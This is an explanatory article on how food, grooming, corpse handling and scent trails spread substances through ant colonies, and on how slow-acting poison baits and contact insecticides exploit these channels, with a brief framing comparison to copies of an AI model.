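# Shared channels as weak points of ant colonies and AI copies: poison baits, trail manipulation and ant mills

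## How ants share food, contact and trails

Ants live in colonies that feed, grow and reproduce largely as units. One or more queens lay the eggs. The workers, all female, do nearly everything else, including digging the nest, tending the brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), guarding the entrance and fetching food. No ant directs the others. Each worker reacts to what is within reach, such as a hungry nestmate, a scent on the ground or a corpse, and many such reactions together produce the colony's order.

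A *shared channel* is any route by which food, substances, signals or instructions pass between members of a group. The main ones in an ant colony are liquid food, touch and scent trails, and they carry harmful things as readily as useful ones. Pest controllers rely on this when they put slow poison in sugar water and let the workers take it home. When does a channel that makes a group effective also let one cause reach all of it? The question also applies to AI copies, which are running instances of one model with the same weights. They have a great deal in common, which raises the question of whether a single intervention could change or stop them all. Ants are a good place to start because biologists have spent decades measuring their channels, in some cases drop by drop.

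### Foragers, nest workers, brood and queens

Most ants in a colony never go out for food. Planckaert, Nicolis and colleagues (2019), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of the food dissemination process and the trophallactic network*, filmed five groups of about 53 black garden ants (*Lasius niger*). On average, only 12 ants in each group fed at the sugar source, and the rest lived on what those 12 brought back.

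Larvae are legless grubs that stay where workers put them and depend entirely on others, but their hunger affects what they are fed. Cassill and Tschinkel (1999), in *Regulation of Diet in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta*, videotaped workers feeding larvae about 1.5 billionths of a litre at a time. The larvae filled up quickly on sugar but kept accepting amino acids, the building blocks of protein, for hours. Larvae full of one food took the other as if they had eaten nothing. Workers tended to feed larvae after drinking amino acids and to feed other workers after drinking sugar. The paper describes a "chain of demand" in which the hunger of foragers determines how fast food enters the nest, and the hunger of larvae and nest workers determines where it goes next. Who receives a substance therefore depends partly on the food that carries it.

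Queens are nearly as dependent. *Worker reproduction of the invasive yellow crazy ant Anoplolepis gracilipes* reports that liquid from workers' mouths makes up at least 89% of what queens of that species eat. *A cuckoo-like parasitic moth leads African weaver ant colonies to their ruin* describes parasitic caterpillars that live in the ants' nests, where workers feed them as if they were brood. Each caterpillar received about 161 feedings in nine hours, compared with 97 for a queen in a healthy colony. The workers neglected their own queen, and she slowly starved.

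### A drop of sugar water on its way to the queen

When a forager drinks sugar water, she stores most of it undigested in her crop, an expandable pouch in front of the stomach that biologists often call the "social stomach". Back in the nest, she opens her mandibles and brings up a droplet, which another ant drinks. This passing of liquid food from one insect to another, usually mouth to mouth, is called *trophallaxis*.

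Howard and Tschinkel (1980), in *The Effect of Colony Size and Starvation on Food Flow*, followed such drops with a radioactive tracer. They set up fire ant colonies of 1,000, 10,000 or 20,000 workers, each with a queen, and withheld food for three days. Then they let 1% of the workers drink labelled sugar water, returned them to the colony and sampled it at intervals. After 48 hours the tracer had reached an average of 46% of the workers in the small colonies, 63% in the medium ones and 69% in the large ones. These differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that food sharing weakened in larger colonies.

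Hunger affected the spread far more. In colonies of 10,000 that had gone one or two weeks without food, the tracer spread from 100 foragers to between 20% and 50% of the workers within an hour and to most of them within six. In well-fed colonies it reached no more than 30% in a day. Direct observation of smaller colonies showed why it spread so fast. Before food arrived, fewer than 5% of the workers were exchanging liquid. Minutes later, about 80% were, in clusters of up to eight, and ants that had just received a droplet gave part of it to another ant. An hour later, this burst of sharing was over.

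The tracer reached the queen late in this process. In the colonies of different sizes, three of eight queens carried it after six hours and six of eight after 48, always in much smaller amounts than most of the labelled workers. The queen's share grew over time as the workers' shares shrank. In the starvation experiment, the fraction of labelled workers with less tracer than their queen rose from 9.5% after one hour to 65% after a day. Workers of some other species turn food into gland secretions before they feed it to the queen. Howard and Tschinkel thought this might be happening here too, though they allowed that a simple statistical effect could produce the same pattern. Because the tracer could come loose from the sugar, their figures are only a rough index of volume, but they do show that something from the drop reaches the queen.

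A few hungry foragers can spread the food they bring home through a colony that is already well fed. Howard and Tschinkel took foragers out of well-fed colonies, starved them for three days, let 100 of them drink food containing a tracer and returned them to their well-fed nestmates. The tracer reached all three queens within six hours and 53% to 73% of the workers within 24 hours. When the separated foragers had also been well fed, it reached only 9% to 17% of the workers and none of the queens.

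Greenwald, Baltiansky and Feinerman (2018), in *Individual crop loads provide local control for collective food intake*, filmed single food exchanges between carpenter ants (*Camponotus sanctus*) that were tagged with barcodes and given fluorescent food. An ant that took food from a forager filled, on average, about 14% of the free space in her own crop. As crops fill, each meal shrinks and food flows into the nest more slowly. This negative feedback works without any ant having to know how full the colony is.

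In the same species, Greenwald, Eckmann and Feinerman (2019) found in *Colony entropy* that food from every forager ended up in practically every ant. They also looked for subgroups that fed mostly among themselves and found hardly any; even the best division of the nest had nearly as many exchanges between groups as within them. No barriers between groups therefore stop food from spreading, but dilution limits how much is passed on. The average exchange moved only about a quarter of the liquid that the donor could have given and the recipient could have held. If food passes from a forager through three more ants in turn, each with room to spare, the last one gets about 2% of the forager's load.

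Food can reach every ant in a group without being shared equally. In *Feeding and Stocking Up*, Buffin, Denis and colleagues (2009) used a medical gamma camera to trace sugar through groups of 200 *Formica fusca* workers. All the ants had some within 30 minutes, but about 50 of them ended up with roughly 80% of it. These groups had no queen or brood, which makes them simpler than a real nest. The flow of food also drops steeply between nests. *Does cooperation mean kinship between spatially discrete ant nests?* reports a test in which ants had access to marked sugar at one nest for 48 hours. Of the 279 workers found with the marker, 252 were on that nest, 22 on a nest connected to it and 5 on an unconnected one.

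### Grooming and the handling of the dead

Ants also touch one another often. In *grooming*, an ant licks a nestmate or a larva and takes into her mouth whatever clings to it. This cleans the nestmate or larva, but it also transfers any dirt, spores or insecticide to the groomer.

Contact between nestmates continues after death, when workers carry the body out of the nest, usually to a refuse pile. This behavior is called *necrophoresis*. Workers tell a corpse from a motionless living ant by smell. According to *Social organization of necrophoresis*, the fatty acids that identify a corpse in some species take 24 hours to build up. *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control* describes a faster method in Argentine ants. A living worker already carries the chemicals that trigger removal, but two volatile compounds, dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, mask them. When she dies, she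 stops making these compounds, they evaporate, and her nestmates carry her off.

Ants that carry away dead nestmates touch whatever is on the corpses. Several researchers have proposed that contact insecticides work partly because healthy ants pick up a dose from the dead they remove.

### Scent trails

A *pheromone* is a chemical that an animal releases and that triggers a response in others of its species. A *trail pheromone* is one that ants lay on the ground and other ants follow. Argentine ants put down droplets of it at intervals as they walk, even when they are only exploring.

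To study how ants follow such a line, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed colonies in an empty arena and analysed some 600,000 positions of individual ants. The ants turned towards the side with more scent, and the scent within about a centimetre ahead of them was enough to predict the turn. The size of the turn depended on the difference in scent between left and right divided by the total, so an ant turns as sharply for 30 units against 10 as for 300 against 100. The pheromone was not visible on film, so Perna and colleagues estimated it from the number of ants that had already walked over each spot. They repeated the analysis assuming that half the scent evaporates every 30 minutes and found much the same rule.

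An ant that follows a scent trail also adds scent to it, which attracts more ants. This is *positive feedback*, a process in which each use of an option makes its further use more likely. Filling a crop has the opposite effect, since each meal makes the next one smaller. Positive feedback lets a colony quickly put hundreds of workers on a new food source. It also lets a small, perhaps accidental, early lead grow until one path has most of the traffic.

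Evaporation is the main limit on how strong a pheromone trail becomes. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes how it removes long detours from the trail networks of Argentine ants. A detour takes more time to walk, so it gets fewer passes and fades, while the direct route stays fresh. Trails fade much faster in some species than in others. The simulation in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* uses a measured figure of about 45 minutes for a black garden ant's trail to become too weak for ants to detect. *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* reports that every *Myrmecina nipponica* ant tested still followed a trail after four hours, and that some effect lasted for about a day. Pharaoh's ants also use a repellent that works as a "no entry" sign at forks. *The Bayesian superorganism*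 suggests that this repellent may keep an attractive trail from growing too strong.

There is some doubt about what the Argentine ant's trail consists of. For over 30 years, researchers thought the key ingredient was (Z)-9-hexadecenal, because it strongly attracts workers. But Choe, Villafuerte and Tsutsui (2012), in *Trail Pheromone of the Argentine Ant*, could not detect it in trails laid by living ants, which suggests that a chemical can attract ants without being a normal part of their trails. They found mainly dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, the same two substances that keep a living ant from being mistaken for a dead one.

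### Argentine ants and army ants

Most of the experiments on poison and trails concern the Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*), a brown ant 2.5 millimetres long that has invaded much of the world. Its colonies have many queens, so killing one does little harm to the colony. *Reproductive inhibition among nestmate queens in the invasive Argentine ant* reports about one queen for every 300 workers in early spring. A colony occupies several nests at once, and workers carry food and brood between them along lasting trails. In summer, such a network can cover 200 square metres, according to *Fast and Flexible*.

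A supercolony is a still larger group, a population whose nests tolerate one another. In Nara, Japan, researchers put together groups of five ants from different parts of the city and saw no hostility, a score of 0 on their index. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* reports that the score averaged about 3.9 against ants from three other supercolonies. The largest European supercolony stretches over 6,000 kilometres of coast, according to *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*. Food is not shared across that whole range. Ants from distant nests would accept each other if they met, but they don't meet, and sugar water travels only as far as the ants that carry it.

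The best-studied army ant, *Eciton burchellii* of Central and South America, has no fixed nest. The workers link their bodies into a ball, called a *bivouac*, with the queen and brood inside. *Dominance and food availability alter avian space use at army ant swarms* describes how the colony stays put for about 20 days and then spends about 15 on the move. It hunts in mass raids that can involve 200,000 ants, according to *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food*. The front of a raid is up to 10 metres wide. *Generic revision of the ant subfamily Dorylinae (Hymenoptera, Formicidae)* reports that no scouts lead the raid. The workers follow trail pheromone, and most of them run where others have just run.

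Army ants also seem to lack trophallaxis, the sharing of liquid food that is so important in many other ants. Meurville, Silvestro and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Ecological change and conflict reduction led to a social circulatory system*, reconstructed the history of trophallaxis across the ant family tree and placed its two main origins outside the army ants' subfamily. Army ants are predators and can carry prey home in their jaws. On the march, they stay together mostly by following the trail and the ants just ahead.

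### Three kinds of shared channel

Ants can pass a poison or pathogen to each other through food, grooming and contact with corpses. Each transfer takes time and usually dilutes it. The spread also depends on live carriers, or at least on nestmates that will handle a dead one. If a poison kills a forager before she gets home, she can't pass it to her nestmates.

Any ant in the colony can read a scent trail directly, without another ant passing the signal on. Ants that arrive later get much the same signal as the first, as long as the scent hasn't evaporated. A person can also lay a trail with synthetic pheromone, which will affect every worker that passes it, but only those workers.

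Ants can also trap themselves, because they both follow trails and lay them. If a column of army ants happens to close on itself, the ants can keep marching in a circle, each following the one in front and renewing the scent trail. No one has to poison them or lay a false trail for this to happen. The circle can continue long after whatever first bent the column is gone, so to free the ants, something has to break the circle itself.

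## Slow poison carried home as food

Toxic ant bait is food mixed with a slow poison. Foragers eat it and carry it back to the nest, where most of the colony stays. *Pest Management of Argentine Ants* (Rust, Reierson and Klotz, 2003) reports that insecticide sprayed around a building typically kills or repels foragers without affecting the queen or the workers in the nest. Pest controllers use bait because it can reach those ants even if nobody knows where the nest is.

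### From the bait to the queen

The foragers first have to find the bait and like it. Argentine ants readily drink sugar water, but the other ingredients matter too. Rust and colleagues offered wild colonies three commercial baits that all contained 5.4% borax, a boron salt. The ants took 12 times as much of the most popular bait as of the least popular. Tastes also differ between species. Argentine ants won't eat the poisoned soybean oil that fire ants eat.

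A forager that has filled her crop lays a scent trail on her way home, which leads other workers to the bait. Biologists call this *recruitment*. A bait needs many recruits because each ant carries so little. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Bait Toxicants for Argentine Ants* (Rust, Reierson and Klotz, 2002) gives the average load as 0.3 milligrams of sugar water per visit. At that rate, it takes more than three million visits to empty a one-litre bait station.

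In the nest, the forager passes on part of her load by trophallaxis, and the ants that receive it pass on part of theirs. Each transfer dilutes the poison, because it mixes with whatever the recipient already has in her crop. Workers die over the following days. The queen depends on them for food, and the tracer experiments with fire ants showed that her share arrives late, so some workers must stay well enough to feed her after the poison has reached them. If she dies or stops laying eggs, no new workers replace the dead ones. An Argentine ant colony has many queens, though, and any that survive can go on laying.

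### The search for a slow poison

The standard requirements for an ant poison come from research on fire ants. The red imported fire ant, a stinging South American species, spread through the southeastern United States from the port of Mobile, Alabama, and Congress set up a programme against it in 1957. In 1964, the entomologists Stringer, Lofgren and Bartlett wrote that a bait poison must not repel the ants, must pass readily from one ant to another and kill the recipients, and must have a delayed effect across at least a tenfold range of doses, preferably a hundredfold.

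A poison has *delayed toxicity* if it leaves its carrier active long enough to pass it on. The poison must work across a wide range of doses because food sharing dilutes it. A forager drinks the bait at full strength, while an ant several exchanges later gets only a fraction of that dose. The poison therefore has to act slowly enough at full strength for the forager to share it, and still kill ants that receive the diluted dose.

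According to Williams (1983), in *The Development of Toxic Baits*, a poison should kill fewer than 15% of the workers by the end of the first day and more than 85% by day 14. To test a chemical, government scientists put 20 hungry workers in a plastic cup, offered them the chemical in soybean oil on a cotton swab and counted the dead for two weeks. They tested the substances that passed on laboratory colonies with a queen, brood and more than 40,000 workers, and then on small field plots.

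It is much easier to find a poison that kills ants than one that kills them slowly at many different doses. Between 1958 and 1981, scientists tested 7,110 substances as baits, including plant extracts and special formulations. Williams sorts 5,730 of them by their effect. Some 86% killed too few ants, and 8% killed too fast at high doses and too few at low ones. About 5% acted late, but over less than a tenfold range of doses. Fewer than 1% did so over a tenfold range, and one compound, mirex, did so over a hundredfold range. Only two of the 7,110 had become commercial baits by 1981. Over the same period, scientists tested just 150 chemicals for pouring directly onto fire ant mounds, and more than 50 of those reached the public.

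Mirex did this well. In Williams's figures, a 1% solution had killed none of the workers after one day, 84% after three and all of them after six. A solution a tenth as strong took up to two weeks but still killed them all. Mirex also worked outdoors. *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies* (Banks, Lofgren and colleagues, 1964) describes a test in which an aircraft spread mirex bait over 960 acres. Researchers found 750 fire ant colonies in the 33 observation plots on that land before treatment and one eight months later.

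Between 1962 and 1978, the United States treated more than 140 million acres with mirex. The Environmental Protection Agency then cancelled its registration. Mirex persisted in the environment, harmed some estuary animals and was a possible carcinogen. The agency conditionally approved its first commercial successor, hydramethylnon, in 1980.

### A window of one to four days

For Argentine ants, researchers have defined the right speed more narrowly, using the *LT50*, the time by which half of the exposed insects have died. In *Delayed Toxicity as a Critical Factor in the Efficacy of Aqueous Baits* (2004), Rust, Reierson and Klotz classed a sugar-water bait as delayed-action if its LT50 was between one and four days. They tested boric acid, which damages an insect's gut, and imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, two nerve poisons related to nicotine.

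| Poison | Concentrations with an LT50 of 1 to 4 days | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid | 0.55% to 3.63% | 6.6 |
| Imidacloprid | 0.00071% to 0.0092% | 13 |
| Thiamethoxam | 0.00002% to 0.0003% | 15 |

By this measure, the two nerve poisons meet the tenfold requirement from the fire ant research, but boric acid does not. Boric acid may do even worse in practice. The 2004 study describes all three poisons as not repellent, but *Toxicity and repellency of borate-sucrose water baits to Argentine ants* (Klotz, Greenberg and colleagues, 2000) reports that ants drank significantly less sugar water when it contained more than 1% boric acid. If that sets the upper limit, the useful range is 0.55% to 1%, which is less than twofold.

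A narrow range of effective concentrations is a problem outdoors because bait dries out. Some commercial stations lose up to 26% of their water in a week and more than 60% in two weeks, according to Rust and colleagues' 2002 paper. A 60% loss roughly doubles the concentration of the poison, so a boric acid bait that starts at the right strength can become too strong before the ants finish it.

A stronger bait kills more of the ants that drink it but can do less harm to the colony, because a forager that soon falls ill shares less food and lays less trail, so fewer ants come to the bait.

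Rust and colleagues saw the effect around homes in Riverside, California, where they tested three strengths of imidacloprid bait. They measured ant traffic by weighing how much plain sugar water ants took from tubes around each house in a day. After four weeks, traffic had fallen by 63% with the weakest bait (0.001%), 46% with the middle one and 34% with the strongest (0.005%). The ants also ate considerably more of the weakest bait in the first week. In the laboratory, the weakest bait took 1.8 days to kill half the ants, compared with 0.7 days for the strongest. Each home was compared with its own traffic before treatment, so the season could account for part of the decline, but it is unlikely to explain why the weakest bait did best.

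Fast poisons can reduce recruitment even when they are not in food. Soeprono and Rust (2004), in *Effect of Delayed Toxicity of Chemical Barriers to Control Argentine Ants*, got ants to forage across surfaces treated with insecticide. Fast poisons such as bifenthrin stopped the ants from recruiting others, so fewer ants walked over the surface and died. Fipronil works more slowly, and it reached more of the colony.

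Even so, some fast baits work. Oi and Oi (2006), in *Speed of Efficacy and Delayed Toxicity Characteristics*, gave laboratory colonies of fire ants a bait containing indoxacarb. More than 85% of the colonies were dead within three days and all of them within six. A standard hydramethylnon bait killed 60% of colonies in nine days. A bait containing spinosad killed none.

Indoxacarb has also had some success in the field. In *The effect of water on the attractiveness and efficacy*, Stead, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested it on fire ant nests in Queensland, Australia. They poked each nest with a stick and estimated how many ants came out in 20 seconds. After 12 and 21 days, nests given dry indoxacarb bait were less active than nests given bait without poison. The result for day three depended on the statistical model. This test measures how many workers respond to a disturbance, so it can't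 show whether the queen is dead.

The success of indoxacarb fits the reasoning behind slow poisons better than it first appears to, because a poison only has to leave its carriers healthy long enough to share it. Hungry fire ants share food quickly. In Howard and Tschinkel's starved colonies, food from 100 foragers reached most of the workers within six hours, so a poison that leaves its carriers healthy for even a day could spread just as far. Argentine ants collect and share bait over several days along their long trails, so bait for them needs a slower poison.

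### Following the food through an orchard

*Distribution of Liquid Food and Bait in Colonies of Argentine Ant* (Ripa, Rodríguez and colleagues, 1999) used red dye to test how far shared food travels. In January 1997, the researchers marked out three plots of 48 by 108 metres in a Chilean citrus orchard and buried an open bottle with a litre of dyed sugar water in the middle of each. One bottle had no poison, and the other two had fipronil at different strengths. On each of the next three days, the researchers collected about 100 ants at each of several distances, crushed them between paper towels and counted the red spots. The table gives the greatest distance at which they found dye along the rows of trees.

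| Time after baiting | No poison | 0.0001% fipronil | 0.001% fipronil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 33 m | 18 m | 12 m |
| 48 hours | 48 m | 21 m | 21 m |
| 72 hours | 54 m | 27 m | 21 m |

The unpoisoned dye went only about half as far across the rows, where there were fewer ant trails. Near the bottle, 70% to 90% of the ants carried it. As many as 21% still did at 54 metres, the edge of the plot, so some of the dye probably went further. The spots grew fainter with distance, which suggests that ants had shared and diluted the food on the way, rather than each drinking at the bottle and then walking.

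The ants also drank less when the sugar water contained fipronil. In three days they took 685 millilitres of the plain sugar water, but only 105 and 103 millilitres of the two poisoned versions. Making the poison ten times weaker brought no clear improvement. Ripa and colleagues concluded that the poison affected workers within 24 hours and reduced both recruitment and trophallaxis. With only one plot per treatment, differences between the plots could explain part of the gap. The experiment also can't separate reduced recruitment from reduced trophallaxis, since ants that collect less food have less to share.

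The larvae's guts showed no red colour, so either the workers had not fed them the sugar or the larvae had quickly broken down the dye. A bait made only of sugar may therefore miss much of the brood. New Zealand's usual bait for large campaigns against Argentine ants contains protein as well as carbohydrate, according to the country's Landcare Research institute.

Dye shows where food went, but not how much poison each ant received. Hooper-Bui, Kwok and colleagues measured this in *Insecticide transfer efficiency and lethal load in Argentine ants* (2015) by labelling sugar, fipronil and hydramethylnon with carbon-14, a rare form of carbon that instruments can detect in tiny amounts. When one ant fed another, she passed on about half of the labelled contents of her crop. If every ant passed on half of what she received, the third ant after the forager would get an eighth of the original load.

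In colonies that had eaten hydramethylnon, live queens carried about a ninth as much poison per unit of body weight as live workers. With fipronil, they carried about a quarter as much. Dead queens had twice as much hydramethylnon as live ones, which suggests that the survivors had received too little to kill them. Dead and live queens had nearly equal amounts of fipronil, but the dead ones had most of it in the thorax and the live ones in the head, so the total dose alone evidently doesn't determine whether a queen dies.

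### Queens that outlive their workers

Hooper-Bui and colleagues think hydramethylnon slows trophallaxis throughout the colony. The workers then stop passing food along before the queens have received a lethal dose, and the surviving queens can rebuild the colony.

Queens also take in less of the poison when they have direct access to it. Hooper-Bui and Rust (2001), in *An oral bioassay for the toxicity of hydramethylnon*, fed it to workers and queens individually. At the highest concentration, workers swallowed almost 12 times as much per milligram of body weight as queens. Queens drank far less once the concentration reached 0.37 grams per litre, perhaps because they could detect the poison, while workers drank more of the strongest mixtures. They concluded that a queen would need several feedings to get a lethal dose. But each extra feeding requires healthy workers, and the poison leaves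 fewer of them.

Hydramethylnon has worked better in other experiments. Mothapo and Wossler (2016), in *The Attractiveness of Toxic Bait is not Always Accompanied by Increased Mortality*, gave laboratory colonies of Argentine ants six commercial baits. Hydramethylnon granules killed 85% to 100% of the workers and 63% to 75% of the queens within 24 hours. Hydramethylnon can therefore kill queens, at least in small colonies and as granules, but a quarter or more of them survived, which could be enough for a colony to recover. The ants ate most of an imidacloprid gel, but few died from it.

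A colony's hunger can matter as much as the poison. *Influence of Toxic Bait Type and Starvation on Worker and Queen Mortality* (Mathieson, Toft and Lester, 2012) tested four baits on groups of 300 workers and 10 queens. After 24 hours without food, three baits killed no queens, and the fourth killed an average of 25%. After 48 hours without food, two baits, one with fipronil and one with boron compounds, killed every worker and every queen. These results fit the tracer experiments, in which hunger greatly increased the spread of food. They also mean that a bait can fail in a well-fed colony even if its poison is suitable.

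A bait can work by stopping the queen from reproducing instead of killing her. Williams describes tests of avermectin, a natural product of a soil bacterium, on laboratory fire ant colonies with at least 45,000 workers. At the lowest concentration, only 30% of the workers had died after 16 weeks, but the queens were sterile. About 37.5 micrograms was enough for a whole colony. In a field test in Georgia, 98% to 100% of the colonies that remained after 12 weeks had no worker brood. A colony without worker brood may look healthy for months, but it shrinks as its workers die of old age.

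The opposite case, in which a bait kills the workers quickly but spares the queens, is more misleading because the ants disappear from view and then return. In their 2003 review, Rust and colleagues write that such baits give a "false impression of good control".

### Termite baits that wait for the moult

Many termite baits delay death in a different way. They contain a substance such as hexaflumuron, which blocks the production of chitin, a main component of an insect's outer skeleton. A termite that eats it can keep feeding and sharing food until the next moult. The new skeleton then fails to form properly, and the termite dies.

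This works because worker termites keep moulting, whereas adult ants never do. When a termite dies depends mainly on its moulting cycle, so a larger dose doesn't usually kill it much sooner. That removes much of the conflict between strength and speed that makes ant baits so hard to design. Workers also moult at different times, so their deaths are spread over weeks and the survivors can keep carrying the bait. The king and queen no longer moult, but they die once too few workers are left to feed them.

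In field trials published in 1994, the entomologist Nan-Yao Su used hexaflumuron to reduce the foraging populations of termite colonies by 90% to 100%. Some of the colonies had more than a million foragers. Foragers are only part of a colony, so their disappearance is strong but indirect evidence that the rest has died. The main drawback is that a colony can take months to collapse.

### Doses too weak to kill

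Because the poison is diluted, many ants in a baited colony get too little to die quickly. Im, Dar and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Effects of Low Concentrations of Boric Acid and Thiamethoxam Baits*, studied how such doses affect Argentine ants. They set up 30 colonies with an average of 294 workers, most with one to three queens. Each colony lived in a narrow tube that opened into a plastic cup, where the ants could forage. Ten colonies received a drop of plain sugar water, ten a drop with 0.2% boric acid and ten a drop with 0.00005% thiamethoxam. They then photographed the tubes and cups daily for three days.

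The drop was 10 microlitres, enough to fill about 35 ants at 0.3 milligrams each, so most of the colony could get no more than a small share. The thiamethoxam drop contained about five billionths of a gram of poison, yet it changed the behaviour of much of the colony. The average number of ants in the foraging area rose from 20 to 192. With boric acid, the average fell from 17 to 8, and the ants packed about 26% more densely into the nest. Colonies that drank plain sugar water showed no significant change.

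Im and colleagues also tracked single ants for 10 minutes in an arena that was half lit and half dark. Ants from all three groups walked about the same distance, so the poisons had not made them faster or slower. But ants from the thiamethoxam colonies spent 18% more time in the light than untreated ants. A weaker aversion to light may partly explain why they left the nest. The boric acid ants showed no such change. Boric acid damages the organs that regulate water, and Im and colleagues suggest that these ants may have huddled together to save moisture.

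Ants that stay in the nest after a little boric acid bring home no more of it. The quick drop in foragers looks like success, but some ants may recover and forage again. Im and colleagues think this might contribute to the brief recoveries that other researchers have seen one to four weeks after baiting. Ants that roam after a little thiamethoxam can still drink, so they might take in more bait and spread it further if they go home and share it, which the experiment did not measure. Homeowners may also mistake the roaming ants for a worse infestation.

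The experiment ended after three days, with most of the ants still alive. In other laboratory tests that UC Riverside (2026) describes, thiamethoxam killed nearly all workers within about a week and boric acid killed about 90% within two weeks, but neither necessarily killed the queen.

### Ants from the next nest

Even a bait that kills every ant it reaches may not clear an area for long. Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2024), in *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, write that baits often fail to control Argentine ants for more than 60 days, because the treated population recovers or ants move in from untreated ground nearby. Colonies can also stop visiting a bait that harms them.

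Argentine ants can easily reinvade a treated area because neighbouring nests in a supercolony tolerate one another, so newcomers meet no hostility from any survivors. A supercolony can also be far larger than the area one bait station can treat, because the poisoned food thins out with distance, as the red dye did in the orchard. Rust and colleagues note that Argentine ants forage as far as 51 metres into neighbouring yards, so a homeowner who baits one garden may be treating only part of a network. Landcare Research advises baiting a strip at least 20 metres wide around the whole infestation, unless a barrier such as a lake protects one side.

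Fire ants can also return, but by founding new colonies. Six weeks after baiting in one of the avermectin trials that Williams describes, every colony left on the treated plots in Florida had lost its worker brood. By September, about five months after baiting, young colonies had moved in.

Attempts to eradicate invasive ants often fail. Stead and colleagues cite a count of 316 documented eradication programmes up to 2016, all of which used bait, and 144 of them succeeded. Zanola and colleagues give a lower success rate of about one in three.

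## One poisoned ant released among its nestmates

Ants have to eat a bait before it can spread, and in the Chilean orchard they drank less than a sixth as much sugar water when it contained fipronil. A poison that kills by touch avoids this problem because an ant can carry it home on her body. In *horizontal transfer*, exposed insects pass an insecticide to unexposed ones through feeding, grooming, contact or the handling of corpses. *Secondary mortality* is the death of insects that never touched the treated source.

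Pest controllers have long supposed that sprays work partly this way. This is hard to prove outdoors, where a dead ant may have picked up the poison directly by walking over the spray. Researchers can rule that out by spraying a few ants in a dish and then putting them among clean ones.

### One sprayed ant among hundreds

Buczkowski and Wossler (2019), in *Controlling invasive Argentine ants, Linepithema humile, in conservation areas*, released single poisoned ants among their nestmates. They put 100, 250 or 500 Argentine ant workers, without queens or brood, in a plastic box with a dark nest tube and sugar water, and gave them two days to settle. Then they marked another worker with a dot of paint, sprayed her with fipronil at the label strength (0.06%) and placed her in the box. They used six boxes for each group size, and additional boxes received an ant sprayed with water instead.

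The sprayed ant, or *donor*, always died within two hours. The table shows the average share of the other workers that were dead at each count.

| Workers in the box | 8 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 27% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 9% | 19% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 5% | 9% | 42% | 55% | 59% | 61% |

No more than 6% of the workers died in the boxes that received an ant sprayed with water.

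Two hours is far less than the one to four days that researchers recommend for a bait. A forager with bait in her crop has to stay well enough to feed others, but a sprayed ant carries the poison on the outside of her body, and any ant that touches her can pick it up, even after she dies. The ants that picked it up got much smaller doses and died more slowly, most of them after the first 16 hours.

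### A ceiling on the number of deaths

Buczkowski and Wossler ground up ants and measured the fipronil in them to find out how much poison passed from one ant to others. Twelve freshly sprayed ants carried an average of 78 nanograms (billionths of a gram) each. Sixty dead recipients from groups of 100 carried an average of 0.49 nanograms each, and 53 of the 60 had less than one. A hundred ants with that average would hold 49 nanograms, so well over half of the donor's load had moved to her nestmates.

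If 0.5 nanograms were the smallest lethal dose, one donor could kill about 156 ants. Every ant in the groups of 250 died, so a donor could kill more than that, but those groups were too small to measure her limit. In the groups of 500, deaths had almost stopped by the fourth day, at an average of 307 per donor (range 260 to 359). Dividing 78 nanograms by 307 deaths gives about 0.25 nanograms per death.

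This figure is rough. Buczkowski and Wossler measured the loads on different ants from the donors in these boxes, and about 15 of the 307 would probably have died anyway, judging by the boxes without poison. The division also assumes that the dead ants shared the whole load, so any poison left on the donor, the survivors or the floor of the box would make the average dose smaller. Buczkowski and Wossler compare the figure with an earlier estimate that 0.39 nanograms would kill half of the Argentine ants treated. This is only a loose check, because the earlier estimate came from tests on cat fleas, adjusted for the greater weight of the ants.

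Whatever the exact dose, the ants can't make more fipronil, so one donor can't kill more ants than the number of lethal doses she carries. Spread evenly, 78 nanograms would give each ant 0.78 nanograms in a group of 100, 0.31 in a group of 250 and 0.16 in a group of 500. Only the third amount is below 0.25 nanograms, which fits the results.

In the groups of 500, 61% of the ants died, although all would have survived if the poison had spread evenly and every ant needed 0.25 nanograms to die. This suggests that the poison spread unevenly, or that some ants were more sensitive than others. The measured loads varied a great deal. One dead ant from a group of 100 had 4.67 nanograms on her, enough to kill 18 ants at 0.25 nanograms each. Uneven spread makes no difference in a small group, where there is plenty of poison for every ant, but in a large group some ants get far more than they need to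 die while others get too little.

The ceiling is a number of ants, not a share of the group. In a colony of 5,000, the same donor could kill about 6% at most, and only more donors or more heavily loaded ones could raise that figure. (Text that one AI agent copies to another has no such ceiling, since copying doesn't use it up.)

Fipronil is so toxic that the difficulty is usually getting it to the ants, rather than having enough of it. Buczkowski and Wossler calculate that a 2.3-litre bottle of the concentrate contains enough to kill about 900 billion Argentine ants at 0.25 nanograms each. The largest supercolony in California has an estimated population of about a trillion. According to the label, the same bottle treats a square 78 metres on a side, and almost all of the spray misses the ants.

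### Poison on the dead

The donors died long before most of their victims, so they may not have needed to be alive to spread the poison. Soeprono and Rust (2004), in *Effect of Horizontal Transfer of Barrier Insecticides to Control Argentine Ants*, added either live or dead donors to laboratory colonies. The live donors did not cause significantly more deaths than the dead ones.

Choe and Rust (2008) give the clearest evidence in *Horizontal Transfer of Insecticides in Laboratory Colonies of the Argentine Ant*. They let ten ants walk for one minute on sand containing 40 parts per million of fipronil, then froze them to death so that they could neither groom nor feed other ants. They put the corpses either in the nest of a small colony, which had 329 ants on average, or in a feeding area 30 centimetres away. After ten days, an average of 235 ants were dead in colonies where the corpses had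 started in the nest and 192 where they had started in the feeding area, compared with 33 in colonies given ten clean corpses. Each treatment had only three colonies, but far more ants died with poisoned corpses than with clean ones.

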